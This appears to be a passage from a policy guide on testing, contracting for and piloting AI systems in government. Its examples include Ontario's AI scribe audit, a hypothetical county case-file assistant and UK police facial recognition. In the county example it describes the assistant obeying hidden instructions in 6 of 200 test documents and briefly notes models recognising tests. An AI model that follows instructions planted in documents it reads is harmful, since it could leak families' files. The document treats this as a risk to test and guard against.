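M-25-22 requires agencies to test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable." This duty is stronger than anything in M-26-04, but the qualifier leaves room for an agency to test very little. OMB suggests agencies consider building a test environment on their own networks. It also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, so an agency probably has no duty to test a text-suggestion feature added to its word processor.

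Most buyers can run a small test. Suppose the county shortlists four bidders and gives each the same 40 closed case files to summarize. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to mark a summary, marking all 160 takes about 53 hours, or seven working days. Forty files are too few to show which of two good products is better, but a fault that affects one file in ten would have a 98.5 percent chance of appearing at least once.

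Federal agencies can share some of this work. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, runs USAi, a platform where agencies try out models before they buy. On March 18, 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI would help GSA measure performance and security in users' real workflows. The two would produce guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. GSA also promised checklists for other agencies.

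FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* reported in May that agencies could rerun model evaluations on GSA's USAi platform as often as they liked. A dashboard showed, among other things, how likely a model was to disclose information it shouldn't. GSA gave no general advice on how often to rerun the evaluations. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said such guidance would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA knew the exact use. Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were on the platform by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reported that in late October GSA was turning USAi into a paid service and offering to handle acquisition and testing for its customers.

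Neither GSA nor NIST appears to have published the promised guidelines or checklists. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that, when the agreement came out, GSA did not answer questions about its scoring rubric or whether it would publish its assessments. If the assessments stay internal, states and counties will learn nothing from them. A federal agency can use the dashboard to rule models out, but the dashboard shows models as they run in GSA's environment, and the agency may buy the same model inside a reseller's product.

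### Ontario's purchase of AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published on May 12, describes how a buyer tested AI products, found serious errors, and approved the products anyway. The products were AI scribes, which record a conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft the medical note. Ontario's Ministry of Health started a programme to bring them to family doctors and other health professionals. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the bidding in consultation with the ministry, the agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which supports doctors' use of digital tools. The bidding produced a list of 20 approved vendors, and the arrangement began in April 2025. Health-care providers may buy from these vendors or from others.

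The bidding had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did moved on to the second, where evaluators scored them out of 530 points.

CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* quotes the Auditor General, Shelley Spence, on gaps in how the systems "were evaluated by Supply Ontario". Her report shows that Supply Ontario did only part of this work. It set the test and gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their own software without the evaluators watching and submitted the notes it produced. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

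They found errors in the notes of all 20 vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve:

- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test, or a finding of "no masses" that nobody in the recording had mentioned.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, and six did so in both.

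Real performance may be worse than this. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but without a live demonstration, they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Like a pass@5 score, that would make an unreliable product look dependable. Two recordings are also too few to show that a product is reliable, though they can expose a bad one. Even two perfect notes would have been compatible with errors in as many as 78 percent of consultations.

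Supply Ontario was equally lenient about documents. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no external audit report or certificate on security, and five supplied neither a threat assessment nor a privacy assessment. The rules let vendors give a date for sending documents later, and all of them declared that they had the paperwork. Where a vendor did send an audit report, evaluators checked whether it was on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether its controls covered AI risks. They accepted the vendors' statements that patient data stayed in Canada. On bias, vendors only had to describe their processes, and nobody asked for test results on patients with different accents. The missing security reports would have been the only evidence on security from anyone other than the vendor, though they would not have revealed a wrong drug name.

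In a second case from the audit, a ministry buying a face-matching service for online identity checks had a test report but did not act on it. The vendor wrote in its 2022 report that its test group of 214 people was "too small", but the ministry neither challenged this nor planned further tests. If 5 percent of the group came from one minority, that would be about 11 people. Even if the system had accepted all 11, its true rejection rate for that minority could have been as high as 24 percent.

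The government accepted most of the criticism. The ministry agreed with all five recommendations addressed to it, and said that the face-matching service would now launch in phases, with tests on diverse users and an in-person alternative. Supply Ontario agreed to require bias test results from vendors and now requires annual security audit reports in all its AI scribe contracts. It promised only to "consider" live demonstrations and to look into whether future products can make doctors confirm that they have reviewed a note. The only change it refused was raising the weights for security, privacy, bias and accuracy, because it considered the combination of mandatory and scored criteria appropriate. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, notes that the auditors return after two and five years to check progress.

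### How a vendor could fail on accuracy and still win

Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4 percent. Presence in Ontario, which included local ownership, partnerships, experience and headquarters, was worth 159, or 30 percent. Vendors needed 371 points, with no minimum on any single criterion. The 20 approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 of the 20 for accuracy and 136 of the 159 for presence in Ontario.

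A vendor that matched these averages but submitted only worthless notes would lose 12 points and finish with 393, passing by 22 points. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a bidder could even score zero on accuracy, bias controls and system security together. That bidder could still reach 407, but only with nearly full marks on everything else.

A vendor with no points for presence in Ontario could score at most 530 − 159 = 371, exactly the pass mark, so even an excellent product would fail if it lost any points on the other criteria. Accuracy was worth at most 20 points.

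Two invented bidders illustrate the effect of different scoring rules. Both get the average 257 points on everything except accuracy and local presence. Maple Notes has a strong Ontario presence but writes useless notes, so it gets 159 points for presence and 0 for accuracy. Clear Notes is a newcomer that writes perfect notes, and it gets 60 for presence and 20 for accuracy. The middle column adds a minimum accuracy score of 14 out of 20, the same 70 percent as the overall pass mark. The last column has no minimum but swaps the two weights, making accuracy worth 159 points and presence 20.

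| Bidder | Ontario's rules | With a minimum on accuracy | With the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple Notes | Approved, 416 points | Rejected | Rejected, 277 points |
| Clear Notes | Rejected, 337 points | Rejected, 337 points | Approved, 424 points |

A minimum score excludes a bad product whatever its other strengths, but it doesn't help a good product, which still needs 94 points for local presence to pass. Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation to set minimum scores but rejected the one that would have fixed this second problem. It also replied that the new minimums will emphasise security and privacy controls, but did not mention accuracy.

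A minimum of 14 might have been difficult to impose because the approved vendors averaged 12. Unless a few very low scores pulled the average down, a typical vendor on the list would have failed. Supply Ontario could then have published a much shorter list, or asked vendors to improve and try again. Either seems better for patients than a list on which more than half the products had recorded the wrong drug.

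In Supply Ontario's defence, vendors had to declare at the first stage that their notes were comprehensive, so accuracy mattered beyond the 4 percent, and OntarioMD told doctors to check every note. But a declaration is the weakest kind of evidence when a buyer ranks evidence by its source, and the evaluators already had notes that contradicted the vendors' declarations. A government may reasonably favour local companies, but it could have used that preference as a tie-breaker between products that had passed on accuracy.

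How well a minimum score screens vendors depends on the test, including how many recordings it uses. Suppose a buyer marks each note as clean or faulty and approves vendors whose notes are all clean on two recordings. A product that writes clean notes 95 percent of the time would have a 90 percent chance of passing, and one that writes them 80 percent of the time would have a 64 percent chance. With 50 recordings and a minimum of 45 clean notes, the better product would have a 96 percent chance of passing and the worse one only 5 percent.

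### What the contract secures

Products change after the award, so the buyer's right to test them has to last as long as the contract. Under OMB memo M-25-22, the vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for an independent evaluation, which here means one that the agency controls and may carry out with its own staff. The test data should resemble the data the system will encounter in use. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet a performance standard before the vendor installs it, and that the vendor go back to the old version if the new one fails.

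OMB undoes much of this by letting vendors do the testing themselves "when most appropriate", a phrase it doesn't define. A busy agency will often find it appropriate because it saves staff time. A vendor that runs the test has to see the test data, which defeats the purpose of withholding it. OMB requires results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, but only "if practicable". Ontario's experience suggests that a vendor's own account is worth little when nobody checks it.

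Letting the vendor run the test makes sense because many agencies have nobody who can, and the vendor knows its own product. A sensible compromise is for the vendor to operate the software while agency staff bring the test files on the day, watch the run, and mark the output. The agency then replaces the files before the next test, so the vendor sees each set only once.

GSA's standard clause for its own contracts, which took effect on October 19, 2026, goes further. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Contractors must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that makes the model more biased,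 less truthful, less safe or less effective. They remain responsible even when another company controls the underlying model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), so a reseller has to get the same promises from its own supplier.

The clause leaves some gaps. The testing right covers automated assessments, so an agency that wants caseworkers to mark summaries should add that. The duty to report changes depends on the contractor noticing and admitting that the product got worse. A contractor could switch to a model that is better on average but worse at the agency's task without telling anyone. Some of the grounds for assessment are also vague. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. If two markers can't agree on whether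 an answer breaks a rule, the contractor can't prepare for the test and the agency has little chance of enforcing the result.

A county can borrow from both texts. For its case-file assistant, it might write in these terms:

- The county may test the product on its own closed files twice a year and after any change of model, prompt or filter, in the configuration its staff use.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of planned changes and keeps the old version running until the county has finished testing, wherever the developer allows it.
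- The county tells the supplier how many errors it found and of what kind, without handing over the files.
- The county may share the results with other public bodies.

The last term matters because M-25-22 only stops contracts from barring disclosure within an agency, so a vendor could comply with it and still forbid the county from warning its neighbours.

The contract also needs a minimum acceptable score, which should usually be lower than the product's score before the award because scores vary by chance. Suppose the product got 90 of 100 summaries right before the award. If the contract requires later versions to do at least as well, an equally good version would fail about four times in ten, and the county would end up arguing with the supplier over random variation. With a minimum of 85, an equally good version would fail only about 4 percent of the time. A version whose true accuracy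 had dropped to 80 percent would still pass about one time in eight, but a larger test would catch it more often.

European buyers had hoped the law would require suppliers to provide some of this evidence. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to produce technical documentation describing their main design choices, and to give customers instructions that state how accurate the system is. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a supplier can decline to provide any of this material unless the contract requires it.

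Even when the duties apply, they will usually not provide an independent test, because suppliers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products may assess their own compliance. Kuehnert and colleagues also leave open whether compulsory disclosure produces better answers than voluntary disclosure. A European agency signing a contract this winter can include the Act's documentation list, so that the supplier owes the documents from the first day, and should also reserve the right to test the system.

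## Using the report to set the limits of a first deployment

After the county signs the contract, an official still has to decide who may use the assistant at first, for which tasks, how often, with what checks and until when. Each of these limits should be based on a finding in the evaluation report or a gap in it.

Suppose the laboratory has now retested the version of the assistant that the supplier will deliver, using 500 closed English-language files from the county's own archive. The laboratory found 12 summaries with a material error, meaning one that could change a decision about the family. In a separate test, the assistant followed instructions hidden in 6 of 200 case documents. The county and these figures are imaginary.

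### From findings to conditions

The approval should not extend beyond the tasks the laboratory tested. The laboratory tested summaries of English files, so the county can approve the assistant to draft those. Earlier tests found that the assistant missed details in documents longer than about 150 pages and got two in five Vietnamese answers wrong, so staff should keep summarising long or Vietnamese files themselves. Only caseworkers should use the assistant at first, because they have the file and can check the draft against it, which a claimant could not do.

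Given the hidden-instruction result, the county should switch off the assistant's email and let it read only the case that the caseworker has open. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could make it email a family's file to a stranger. A hidden instruction could still distort a summary, but the caseworker would have a chance to notice. The county should also approve only the tested model version, prompt, filters and temperature, since the result of 12 errors in 500 applies only to that configuration.

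The error rate determines how many summaries staff can safely handle and how closely they must check them. The upper end of its interval is a sensible threshold for halting the deployment. Monitoring should cover what the laboratory could not measure, especially how many errors caseworkers notice. The approval also needs an expiry date, because suppliers replace models every few months and an approval with no end date tends to continue without review.

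Strict conditions make a pilot less useful. If a third of the county's files contain a document of more than 150 pages, excluding them means that the assistant saves a third less time and the pilot produces no evidence on the hard cases. The county can get that evidence safely through shadow use, in which a caseworker writes the summary by hand as usual and only afterwards compares it with the assistant's draft.

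### What federal agencies must do before an official accepts the risk

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, health or access to government services. A use can still be high-impact if a human oversees it. If caseworkers decided claims from the assistant's summary without opening the file, an agency would have trouble arguing that the summary was not a principal basis.

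Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and prepare plans to reduce the risks. The tests and plans must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in real use. If it cannot access the vendor's code, model or data, it must test another way. M-25-21 suggests sending questions to the service and observing its answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting results back.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment. It describes the purpose, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in development then reviews it for concerns and gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk and must sign.

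This review is much less independent than an outside evaluation. The reviewer works for the agency, may only read documents, and cannot block the decision. An outside report could supply the evidence, but M-25-21 doesn't require one. The signature still has some value, because an official who has received written objections can't later say that nobody raised them.

Agencies can avoid these duties in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it meets four conditions:

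- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out when possible, with enough notice to decide.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

M-25-21 does not say how large or long a "limited" pilot may be, so a first deployment could run for months without an independent review. The pilot exemption is reasonable for trying out an idea on a few volunteers. Using it for the county's assistant would be a poor choice, because a wrong summary harms a family just as much during a pilot as after it.

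The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would raise the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary as far as the law allows.

### A pilot sized from 12 errors in 500

Twelve errors in 500 summaries is 2.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.4 to 4.1 percent. The county writes 2,000 summaries a month, so at full volume the assistant would make about 28 to 83 material errors a month. If caseworkers caught four in five, about 6 to 17 would remain.

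The laboratory measured the error rate, but "four in five" is a guess at the share of errors caseworkers would catch. If they caught only two in five, 17 to 50 errors a month would get through. Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on how many errors staff make today. Suppose a check of hand-written summaries finds material errors in about 1.5 percent, or 30 a month. The assistant would then be an improvement even at the top of its error range if caseworkers caught four in five errors, but it could easily be worse if they caught two in five.

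The pilot should be small enough for a second person to read every draft summary, because the county needs that check to learn how many errors caseworkers miss. At 400 summaries a month and 20 minutes each, the second reader would need about 133 hours a month, or most of one full-time job. Three months would give 1,200 summaries with about 17 to 50 material errors, and caseworkers who catch four in five would miss 3 to 10 of them.

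The review rule requires the caseworker to check every draft against the file and note the page that supports each date, amount, name and court order. During the pilot, a second reader checks the same draft within two working days, without seeing the caseworker's corrections, and nobody acts on the summary until that second check is done.

Two separate readings also help to estimate how many errors both readers missed. Suppose caseworkers find 23 errors and second readers find 24, with 19 in common. The second readers caught 19 of the caseworkers' 23, or 83 percent. If they caught the same share of all errors, the total was about 24 / 0.83, or 29. The two groups found 28 different errors, so both missed about one. By the same reasoning, the caseworkers caught 19 of the second readers' 24, or 79 percent. These estimates are too optimistic if some errors are hard for everyone to see, such as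 a letter missing from the summary.

The county should expect about 10 errors a month in 400 drafts, or about 17 if the true error rate is at the top of the laboratory's interval. It could pause the pilot if the two readers find 17 or more in any month. An assistant with a true error rate of 2.4 percent would trigger this rule by chance in about 2 percent of months, or in 5 percent of three-month pilots. If the true rate were twice as high, the rule would pause the pilot in the first month about 73 percent of the time, and within three months 98 percent of the time. A monthly count would catch the worst failures too late, so a single summary that contains another family's details or an invented allegation of abuse should stop the pilot the same day.

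At the end of the first deployment, the county expands use if reviewed summaries are at least as good as hand-written ones. They meet this standard if second readers find no more than nine errors that caseworkers missed in 1,200 summaries, because the upper limit of the confidence interval is then 1.4 percent, just under the 1.5 percent error rate for hand-written summaries. If the error rate before review is 2.4 percent, caseworkers who catch four in five errors would meet the standard about 93 percent of the time, and caseworkers who catch half would meet it only about 9 percent of the time.

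All of this arithmetic depends on assumptions that the pilot has to check:

- Live files resemble the closed ones in the test. A live file is often missing documents, and the assistant may fill the gaps.
- Caseworkers check as carefully in the third month as in the first, and the caseworkers in the pilot resemble the rest. The county should choose them at random, because volunteers may be unusually keen.
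- Errors are spread fairly evenly. If most of the 12 came from custody disputes, those families face a much higher rate than 2.4 percent.
- Readers agree on what "material" means. If two of them mark the same 50 drafts and often disagree, none of the counts can be trusted.
- The 1.5 percent for hand-written summaries comes from readers who used the same definition.

### The decision record

The county can fit all of this on one page.

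| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| System | Case-file assistant, model version 2.1, with the supplier's prompt and filters of December 1, 2026 |
| Decision | Pilot from January 11 to April 9, 2027 |
| Evidence | Laboratory report: 12 material errors in 500 summaries (1.4 to 4.1 percent); 6 hidden instructions obeyed in 200 documents |
| Permitted use | Draft summaries of English files, by 20 caseworkers chosen at random |
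| Not permitted | Vietnamese files, documents over 150 pages, use by claimants, decisions on claims |
| Volume | At most 400 summaries a month |
| Human review | Caseworker checks every draft against the file; second reader checks the same draft within two working days |
| Settings | Email off; access to the open case only; temperature as tested |
| Monitoring | Errors per month, share that caseworkers catch, minutes per review, complaints from families |
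| Pause | 17 material errors in a month, one leak, or one invented allegation; the quality manager can order it alone |
| Expansion | At most nine missed errors in 1,200 summaries |
| Not known | How many errors caseworkers catch; how the assistant handles live files |
| Independent reviewer | "Four in five is a guess. Staff may check less carefully by March." |
| Response | The reviewer receives the share caught every month |
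| Changes | Only the director may loosen a condition, in writing, with evidence; the privacy officer gets a copy the same day |
| Expiry | April 9, 2027, or any earlier change of model, prompt or filter |
| Risk accepted | Director of social services, signature and date |

The director signs and the quality manager orders the pause because the person running the project would have the most to lose from stopping it. The record has an entry on changes because the pause would do little if the project team could quietly raise the limit from 17 to 30 after a bad month.

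### Police facial recognition in the UK

British police loosened one such condition, the match threshold for face searches of the Police National Database, in 2024, and the public learned of it a year later. Officers can search the database's roughly 19 million custody photos for an unidentified face, for example from CCTV. The software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, gives each photo a similarity score and returns a list of candidates whose scores exceed the threshold.

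The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test facial recognition software. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. NPL searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, divided equally between men and women and among Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, to measure how often the software found them, and 3,914 for people who were not, to measure how often the software returned a match anyway.

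| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The problem is false matches in searches for people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was 9.9 percent, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could be from about 5 to 15 percent. Even 5 percent would be more than 100 times the rate for White people.

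At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found the right person less often. It did so in 98 percent of searches for Asian people, 91 percent for White people and 87 percent for Black people. On these figures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, because the differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant and the software still found the right person in 97.4 percent of searches.

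However, the figures may not apply to police work. The test photos were sharp and well framed, while images from crime scenes often aren't, and NPL warned that the threshold might need adjusting for image quality. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives each search more chances of a false match. It also contains a different mix of people. NPL left the operators' visual checks out of its test.

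A false match can make a suspect of someone whose photo is in the database. NPL worked out who would be falsely matched if searches followed the pattern of police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men accounted for 27 percent of the top false candidates but about 7 percent of the arrests. Their share of false candidates would probably be lower in a database with proportionally fewer Asian men than NPL's, which was evenly divided.

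### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The main account of what happened next is Wilding and Boffey's investigation for the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's summary of a later inspection, *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, dates both the announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal to November 2024.

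The police had a real argument against the higher threshold. A search that returns nobody leaves a burglary or missing-person case unsolved, and forces said in the NPCC's documents that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The NPCC accepted that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but judged the harm to operations too great. Police and the Home Office also relied on human review. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer both look at any match, that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that officers must corroborate it before they act.

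Critics thought this gave too much weight to convenience. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raised the question of whether facial recognition is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, said there was no evidence of harm to individuals but that this was "more by luck than design", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

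The two sides disagreed partly because nobody had published the most important figure, how many of the lost leads were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8 in 100 correct matches. If that held in police work, nearly all the lost leads would have been false, and the forces would have given up very little. But correct matches score lower on blurred CCTV images, so the forces may have lost many good leads. They could have found out by following up a few hundred searches at both thresholds.

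The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office did say that, at that threshold, the software would return the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person was in the database. In NPL's results, the rate reaches 99 percent only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so police were probably using a threshold in that range, where the gaps between ethnic groups are large.

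The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could not object because it learned of the bias only about a week before its statement of December 5, 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. A US agency that dropped a required safeguard for a high-impact use on operational grounds would have needed a waiver under M-25-21 and would have had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

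### What happened in 2026

In January, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he spent 10 hours in a cell, and that officers laughed at how little he looked like the man in the image. His photo was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. Thames Valley Police wrote that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves. That human review had failed to stop the arrest, though we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

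In August the ICO published the last of its first five audits of police forces. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, the ICO made 107 recommendations and found that Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the national database. The Home Office and NPCC told the ICO they were dealing with the algorithm's bias through training, oversight reports, equality assessments and plans to replace the algorithm.

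HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, published *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* in November after visiting seven forces and the agency. The report calls the technology a valuable tool when used appropriately and finds that the public generally supports it. But less experienced investigators did not always know they had to corroborate a match. The inspectors couldn't establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance, which weakens the operational case for the lower threshold.

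The inspectors also found that the checks on human review were missing in most places. Forces have to audit at least 1 percent of their searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports NPCC figures for England and Wales in which only 12 of 43 forces could show that they had done this. Two of those audited the required number and ten audited more. Of the rest, seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent incomplete returns or none. In a Home Office survey, nearly two-thirds of the 779 users who answered could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

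The long-term remedy is different software. NPL separately tested an algorithm from the French company Idemia, which the Home Office had chosen through open bidding. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office planned to trial it in early 2026. Police were still trialling it in November, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that they continued to use the old algorithm at biased settings. The inspectorate wants a national system in place by December 2027.

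Idemia's result is encouraging, but it does not ensure that police will keep the recommended setting. Cognitec's software also had a setting, 0.85, at which NPL found no significant difference in false matches, and police had chosen not to keep a stricter threshold. If forces find that Idemia's recommended setting returns too few leads, they will be tempted to loosen it too. The Home Office says that police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy", and its summary does not mention telling the regulator first.

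The case also shows why an approval should expire. Version 5.5 dates from 2020, and Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time NPL's report came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its upgrades greatly reduced the bias, but NPL's report doesn't test that claim because it covers only the version in use. An expiry date would at least have forced somebody to ask why police were still using version 5.5.

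### What monitoring adds to a test

Had forces recorded what became of each match, the argument over the threshold could have been about evidence. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report numbered AI 800-4, explain why such evidence can come only from use. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled conditions, which can't reproduce the variety of real users and inputs, quite apart from the problem of models that recognise a test. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories. For the county they might look like this:

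| Category | What the county could watch |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Material errors per 100 drafts, by type of case |
| Operations | Outages and slow responses |
| Human factors | Share of errors that caseworkers catch; minutes per review |
| Security | Hidden instructions in incoming letters |
| Compliance | Use outside the permitted tasks or by other staff |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of families appeal or complain more often |

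The human factors row matters most here, because no laboratory could have measured how carefully the county's staff would read in their third month. Rao and colleagues found that human factors were neglected and came up more in their workshops than in the literature.

Monitoring can also find rare faults. A fault that affects one summary in 2,000 would have a 22 percent chance of appearing in the laboratory's 500 summaries and a 45 percent chance in the pilot's 1,200. In a year at full volume it would appear about 12 times, but somebody has to notice it, and that gets harder as the volume grows. If second readers check only 100 of the 2,000 summaries each month, they would read 1,200 a year and have the same chance of seeing the fault as in the pilot.

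Sampling is also slow to reveal a decline. With 300 checked summaries a quarter, the county would expect about 7 errors at the old rate. An alarm set at 13 errors would go off by chance in about 3 percent of quarters, and would catch a doubling of the error rate only about two times in three. The county should therefore keep a second source of warnings that covers every summary, such as families' complaints and appeals.

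Rao and colleagues describe several unsolved problems with monitoring. Workshop participants wanted baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review, but had no agreed way to set them. Correct answers to compare with are often late, expensive or unavailable, so a county may learn that a summary was wrong only when a court says so. Pop-up surveys tend to reach only unhappy users, and monitoring can expose private information. Rao and colleagues don't test any solutions, so a county can use their report as a checklist of problems but not as a guide to solving them. However, the county has the case file for every summary and can check any of them.

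### Updating the file after the pilot

Suppose the pilot ends with 29 material errors in 1,200 drafts, or 2.4 percent, the same rate the laboratory found. But caseworkers caught 8 of 10 errors in the first month, 5 of 9 in the second and 4 of 10 in the third. They missed 12, three more than the expansion rule allows. At full volume, that would be about 20 uncaught errors a month, compared with the original estimate of 6 to 17. This is still below the 30 in hand-written summaries, but the interval around that estimate reaches 35, and the number missed rose from two in the first month to six in the third.

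The laboratory's finding held up in live cases and stays in the file, so the county should not conclude that the assistant failed. The assumption about review did not hold, so the new record should replace "four in five" with the pilot's figures for each month. The director could then approve another three months at the same volume with a different review rule, such as a daily limit on drafts per caseworker, or one deliberately wrong draft a week to keep reviewers alert. The second reader would have to remove the planted errors before anyone relied on those drafts.

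The supplier should receive a list of the 29 errors by type, and the laboratory could build similar cases into its next test. Rao and colleagues describe feeding results from use back into testing as one of the main benefits of monitoring. Widening the approval requires new evidence, even if the software hasn't changed. M-25-21 counts a change in the context, scope or purpose of use as a "significant modification" when it makes earlier evaluations misleading. Opening the assistant to claimants or to Vietnamese files would qualify.

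The January record should stay in the file unaltered next to the April one. If a family later challenges a decision from February, the county will need to show what it knew when it let the assistant write that summary.
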